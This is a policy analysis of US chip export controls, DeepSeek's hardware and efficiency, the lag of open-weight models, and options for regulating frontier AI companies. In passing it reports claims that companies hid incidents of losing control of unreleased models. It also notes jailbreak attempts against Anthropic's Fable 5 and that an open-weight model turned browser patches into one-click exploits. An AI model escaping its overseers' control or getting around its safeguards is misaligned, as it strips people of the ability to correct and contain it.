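CAISI compared the cost of V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar enough in both ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Some of this variation may come from how the companies charge. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. It charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but only a fifth as much for repeated input, which the system has already stored. These prices depend on profit margins as well as on the compute used.

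### The chips behind the models

By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best AI chips, which the United States had not yet restricted. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could therefore run large experiments from the beginning.

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s that went to China during the year when their export was legal. American officials had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that met the new limits. But Nvidia could reduce the connection speed of finished A100s by blowing fuses built into them, and needed only minor changes to turn the H100 into the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that its rules wouldn't work as intended. The government didn't ban the export of H800s to China until October 2023.

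DeepSeek may also have had chips that the rules prohibited. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis said that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China at the time, but it had never been allowed to sell the H100 there. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. Some Chinese media also reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the company used H800s, and V3's design supports this for V3, since much of its software makes sense only for chips with slow connections. DeepSeek may have trained both models on H800s and used other chips for research or for serving customers.

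Huawei's chips became more important in 2026. DeepSeek tested some of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and in June a Chinese team completed a round of post-training for V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen as participants, but not DeepSeek. Because V4-Pro is an open-weight model, the team could have done this without DeepSeek. The project shows that Huawei's chips can update all the parameters of a very large model, but not that they can handle a full pre-training run or that DeepSeek used them to make V4.

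The evidence that DeepSeek uses Huawei's chips for inference is much stronger. At the end of September it released versions of several of its software libraries for Huawei's chips, and on 1 December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling a substantial part of DeepSeek's traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the system produced around 138 tokens a second for each request. Half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, partly because the system had already stored most of the input. The code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

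V4.1-Flash suits hardware that is short of fast memory because it reads few parameters for each token and keeps a small cache. Its 552 billion main parameters still have to fit into the combined memory of several chips, however. The design reduces the disadvantage of using Huawei's chips but doesn't increase their supply.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that each company supplies what the other lacks, since DeepSeek can't buy all the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps by 2027. They also say Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in many versions because only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet the intended standard.

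DeepSeek is also trying to design its own chip. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported in July 2026 that the company had been working on it for about a year. ChinaTechNews' *Facing US export controls, China's DeepSeek plans to make its own chips* (2026) adds that the chip is for inference rather than training, and that DeepSeek probably aims to depend less on both Huawei and Nvidia. OpenAI has announced an inference chip too, so export controls can't be the only reason to design one. A new design wouldn't remove China's shortages of advanced manufacturing and memory.

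### What DeepSeek showed about the controls

In the weeks after R1's release, analysts drew opposite conclusions from it. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up the progress they were meant to slow. American companies could solve problems by adding chips, while Chinese engineers had to find more efficient methods. Once China can make advanced chips, it will have both the methods and the hardware. On this view, the United States would do better to invest at home than to try to hold its rivals back.

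RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) blames gaps and delays in the export controls. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the controls began and its H800s before the government corrected the mistake that had allowed their sale. China also gained from smuggling, from hundreds of thousands of chip dies that TSMC made for Huawei in violation of the rules, and from the five months between the first reports of a ban on high-bandwidth memory and the ban itself. RAND concludes that the United States should tighten the controls and extend them to inference chips such as the H20.

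CSIS agrees that the first rules were flawed and late, but puts more weight on how they still held DeepSeek back. In July 2024, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1's success, DeepSeek temporarily had to stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone. CSIS expects the controls to have their largest effects later, as American companies build clusters that China can't match.

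These accounts overlap. Brookings also mentions smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, and CSIS accepts that the controls steered Chinese engineers towards methods that suited the H800. *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (University of Virginia, 2025) combines the two views. It finds that DeepSeek exploited gaps in the rules and still needed very good chips, but also that outside constraints encouraged it to work on problems that richer companies had neglected. The main disagreement is over whether the controls made Chinese AI better overall than it would have been without them.

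The evidence suggests that chip scarcity is not the main source of efficiency. If it were, DeepSeek should have been clearly more efficient than companies with plenty of chips. But in the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, used training compute far more efficiently than DeepSeek, and the American company Magic later matched V4-Pro's base model with a fiftieth of the compute. RAND adds that if having less compute led to better research, small start-ups would lead the field. CSIS also notes that High-Flyer worked obsessively on efficient computing before the controls existed, because trading firms compete on speed.

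Judging the chip controls also requires knowing which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them. If it relied mostly on chips bought before the export rules or between rounds of them, closing those gaps should have slowed it down. If it relied on smuggled chips, the problem is weak enforcement. RAND argues that an earlier ban on the H800 would have forced DeepSeek to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. On 2,048 H20s, V3's pre-training would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. But if DeepSeek really had 30,000 H20s, it could have used them all and finished in under a month. An earlier ban would have made V3 more expensive and left fewer chips for research and users, but it might not have prevented the training run.

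At the training speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could also have pre-trained V4-Pro in about 33 days. The chips that DeepSeek may have had by early 2025 were thus enough for a final pre-training run in 2026. The controls could have held DeepSeek back only by limiting its experiments, its reinforcement learning and the number of users it could serve.

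Records of how DeepSeek divided its compute among these uses would show how much that hurt it. Without them, the growth of its training runs gives a hint. V4-Pro came sixteen months after V3 and took about three times as much pre-training compute. That is a little more than a doubling each year, while the world's largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. The slower growth is consistent with a chip shortage, but DeepSeek may also have chosen smaller runs to keep its models cheap to use.

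RAND argued that the controls only needed time to work. If so, DeepSeek's lag behind American models should have grown after the gaps in the controls closed. In early 2025, CSIS considered DeepSeek's models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, a lag of about half a year. CAISI put the lag at eight months in April 2026, but the two estimates use different methods, so the difference may mean nothing. So far, DeepSeek has neither fallen far behind nor caught up under the controls, though Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad throughout that period.

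The strongest evidence that the chip controls still limit compute is that DeepSeek remains short of it almost two years after R1, even though its models are much more efficient and it has a second chip supplier. That evidence would weaken if DeepSeek pre-trained a model near the frontier on Huawei's chips and could serve it to everyone who wanted to use it. Limits on Nvidia's sales would then matter much less to DeepSeek, and any remaining US leverage over its hardware would come from the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment.

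## How the same trends affect the regulation of AI companies

Rules for AI companies work best when only a few companies can build dangerous models, those companies are under the jurisdiction of the government that makes the rules, and each one keeps control of its models. Cheaper training weakens all three conditions by bringing in new developers, many of whom are abroad and some of whom publish their models for anyone to download. The growth of inference compute has mixed effects. Long reasoning is expensive, so most people depend on large hosted services that a government can supervise. But companies also use inference to develop models they may never release.

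Existing rules impose similar requirements. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state and international frameworks generally require companies to publish a safety plan, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. Nearly all also require companies to protect their models from theft. Many require incident reports, which are due within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. The frameworks differ more in which models and companies they cover.

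### More developers, more of them abroad

"Frontier developers" usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts these three clearly ahead but also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials who can get to know three companies well can't do the same for thirty, particularly if half of them are in another country.

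Caputo (2025) warned that rules built around large pre-training runs would become less effective as companies moved away from such runs, which had made the main developers easy to find. The largest companies have since sped up their pre-training again, so they remain easy to find. The companies that follow them are harder to find because they need much less compute.

Epoch AI lists an example in which Moonshot produced a model comparable to Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the training compute. Grok 4, from July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 148. The scores' margins of error overlap, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

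Many customers now use models from outside the United States. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. For many routine tasks, a cheaper model could cost as little as one-fiftieth of the price of a leading one. OpenRouter isn't representative, since most Claude users, for example, get it elsewhere. But the ranking shows that American customers can easily switch to a developer that American safety rules don't cover.

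Even rules that cover foreign sellers, as the EU's do, give a government little leverage over a developer that publishes its model for free.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once or take the model offline, but it loses both options once it publishes the parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model. The developer can test it before release but can't supervise how people use it afterwards.

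Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

| What Epoch AI compared | Lag of open-weight models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
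| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures compare only publicly known models, so they leave out any lead companies have from undisclosed in-house models.

The difference between general and cyber capabilities matters for regulation. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios says rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag for open-weight models is still at the low end of Amodei's range. Developers that are behind can apparently catch up on well-known benchmarks before they catch up in hacking.

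If a leading company discovers a dangerous capability and reports it, the government has roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same capability. That is enough time to warn hospitals and repair some software, but not to pass a law.

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI also showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

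The open-weight lag also depends on which companies publish their models. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open models, seemed to be doing the same, though it planned to offer open versions eventually. Other companies had become more open, including Baidu, which gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If a few leading Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag could grow quickly without any change in algorithms or chips.

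American law may limit what the government can do about open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves only a narrow path to regulating them. It is also unsettled whether a model's parameters count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections whether or not they do.

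### Why expensive inference helps regulators

As Ord argues, the compute needed for long reasoning limits what people can do on a large scale with downloaded or stolen models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An agent that processes 10 million tokens to complete a task therefore uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting attention. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would finish the task in a little under three hours. A criminal group could easily rent enough computing power for a handful of such tasks, but a company that wanted to complete a million a day would need about 115,000 H100s.

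Widespread use of a strong model therefore depends on large data centres, even if the model is free. A government that has no power over the developer can still regulate the companies that run those data centres. Some American proposals would do this by making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Such rules would do little to stop the criminal group, which needs few chips and can rent them in another country.

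Hosting a model also lets a company watch for misuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that no company can yet make these safeguards perfect. The company aimed to make any broadly effective method of getting around them very expensive to find, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. When someone runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the developer does none of this monitoring.

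The protection that expensive inference provides doesn't last long for any one capability, because the price of inference at that level of capability falls several-fold each year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year of their release. By then, a user may not need a company to host the model.

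### Models that stay inside the company

When companies use inference to produce training data for the next model, their strongest system may exist for months before customers see it. They may also use it for much of the work of building its successor. A law that applies only from release does not cover this period.

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations complain that AI companies haven't been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The signatories want mandatory, independent evaluations before a company deploys a model internally as well as before it offers one to customers.

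Regulating AI companies directly suits this problem better than chip controls do. An inspector inside a company can ask what an unreleased model has been doing, whereas export officials only know how many chips the company has. But the inspector needs a legal right to be there. The White House has also started informally pressing companies to accept outside scrutiny. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

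### Company rules that depend on compute thresholds

Many duties on AI companies apply only above a training-compute threshold, so efficient training can exempt a developer from them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on the capabilities index. Four open-weight models in the same data, from July 2025 to January 2026, are far more capable than GPT-4 but took less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

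| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A developer that repeated GPT-4's training run today would automatically be subject to the EU's heavier duties, while the developers of the four stronger models would be subject to them only if the European Commission designated their models individually.

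### Rules based on the company

Legislators can instead write rules for companies above a certain size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A law could identify these developers by their annual spending on AI research and development.

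Better algorithms affect a trigger based on company spending much less than a FLOP threshold. If a leading company learns to train its next model with a tenth of the compute, that model might fall below a FLOP threshold. But the company will probably still spend as much as before, on more experiments or a stronger model, and so remain covered by the spending trigger. The rule can also apply to everything the company does, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and models it keeps in-house. Officials don't have to decide how many FLOP of inference equal one FLOP of training.

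California's SB 53 relies partly on company size. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The revenue test reduces the number of companies covered, but the law still depends on the compute threshold. If more efficient training lets a large company keep its models below 10²⁶ FLOP, those duties don't apply to it, whatever its revenue.

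Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can build. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a strong model before it sells anything. DeepSeek charges low prices and publishes its models, yet *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) mentions a report that it raised $15 billion in October from investors including Tencent. A spending test would count that money once DeepSeek spent it.

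Both tests fail to cover companies that follow the leading developers using fewer resources. A law covering every developer that spends at least $1 billion a year on research and development would easily cover OpenAI. But MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent less than $220 million on research compute over a year, would probably be exempt even if they were American. Lowering the threshold to $100 million might include them, but it would also cover companies whose AI research has nothing to do with dangerous models.

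A company test therefore works well for regulating whoever reaches a capability first, but badly for the many who reach it later. It also misses anyone who downloads a strong model and removes its safeguards, which costs very little.

### The dispute over distillation

A company that hosts its model keeps the parameters secret but has to show customers the outputs, and a rival can train on those. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold if the new model has to be good at a broad range of tasks.

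Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The method works less well for small models. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well in many settings.

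OpenAI and Anthropic have made their outputs harder to use in this way. According to one unnamed person cited by The Business Times, these safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, though the company was also facing new limits on the chips it could rent.

The effect could still be large, though. If losing access to the outputs of American models tripled the compute a follower needed, its lag would grow by about six months if algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, and by twelve months at 3×, according to the formula used for chip controls. The catch-up rate would probably slow too. A leading company could go further and withhold its strongest model from the public, or sell it only to selected customers. That would make distillation harder, but fewer outsiders could see what the model can do.

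Some American officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models themselves. Tech Policy Press describes suggestions that the government would soon impose export controls and other limits on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

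Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies that banning open models would be a terrible idea, because these models give smaller businesses a choice and support competition. But it argues that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. This distinction is sensible for companies the government can reach. Once a foreign company has published a model, however, the government can regulate only the businesses that host or use it.

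### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The American government can act quickly against a hosted model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models.

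The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen only a narrow technique that revealed minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

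Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June. It lifted the restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 was back in public use on 1 July. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress.

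The government acted on what it believed a model could do, without needing a compute threshold, and the company removed the model from the market almost at once. No government could have an open-weight model withdrawn that way. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the chain, because the developer loses control of a model once its weights are published.

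The legal basis is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives only its outputs. The government has also kept its rules for new models secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the public doesn't know which models the rules cover. ARI (2026), in a separate August report, says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, fears that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics.

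Chatham House also objects that stopping a model just before release doesn't slow its development. Anthropic's researchers could keep working on the next one. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that foreign customers may look for other suppliers if an American official can switch off their AI system overnight. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative because nobody can switch them off.

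### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues compare in the newsletter *Transformer*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main rule |
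|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government staff inside the companies | models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the growth of inference inside companies, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to development.

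If CAISI capped a company's training compute, the cap would weaken each year like any other compute threshold. A cap on capability growth wouldn't have this problem, but CAISI would need to measure capability reliably, including what a model can do with a large inference budget.

The SAFE AI Act's timing is also a problem. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At an efficiency rate of 10× a year, the training compute needed for today's capabilities would fall about 32-fold in that time. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, they would have passed today's frontier well before the measures started. The draft also had only one Republican backer.

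### China's rules on releasing models abroad

China has begun to use its own power over developers. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent the technologies from spreading improperly or being misused, for example to write malicious software. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

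EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that, since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register some transfers in advance. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish their models and license them abroad. People outside China could already use both companies' models, so the change concerned transferring the technology.

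The draft treats hosted access almost the opposite way from the American order against Anthropic. It covers models that a company deploys on servers overseas, but it excludes access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that websites and mobile apps are also exempt, even when they use a restricted model. Foreigners could therefore use a restricted model while the Chinese company kept control of it.

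Stan reports that, according to the CCTV-linked account, the rules cover a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP and with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fall below the first two limits. Efficiency gains also weaken the parameter limit, if Z.ai is right that its GLM-5.4 matches much larger models. The ranking would still cover an unusually efficient model, as long as officials can agree on how to measure capability.

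Some of the draft has little to do with model size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists bans on exporting both models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, according to Xinhua, and China couldn't recall it anyway.

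### Whether company rules last longer than limits on compute

Supporters of company rules can point out that these rules depend on what a model can do. Two equally capable models get the same result on a test for help with cyberattacks, even if one took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the other took 10²⁴. A regulator worried about long reasoning can repeat the test with a larger inference budget. Officials don't need to predict how fast algorithms will improve. The June order also took effect within hours, whereas a chip control can take years to make a difference.

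Frontier AI development is still mostly limited to a few companies, because those with the most chips tend to reach new capabilities first. These companies are mostly American and earn their money from hosted services. A government that wants to learn early about a new danger therefore knows which companies to ask.

Critics of this approach can answer that American rules, such as testing requirements, don't bind foreign developers like Moonshot, whereas American chip controls slow Moonshot down whether or not it cooperates. Even if every American company complied, a foreign developer could publish an equally capable model some months later. A single developer can also make a dangerous model public, even if every other company keeps its own models on private servers.

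Both arguments fit the evidence, but they concern different models. Company rules can keep working for the newest systems as long as only a few companies lead and they keep their models on their own servers. For any given capability, the rules become much less effective once open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months. After that, hosts can still limit large-scale use, but they can do little about someone with a few thousand dollars and a single target.

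Chinese regulators could lengthen that period by refusing to let a company publish a model with dangerous abilities. Registration gives them a chance to look at a model before release, which no American agency has with a Chinese developer. So far there is no sign that they have used registration to delay a release, and DeepSeek and MiniMax received approval within a week.
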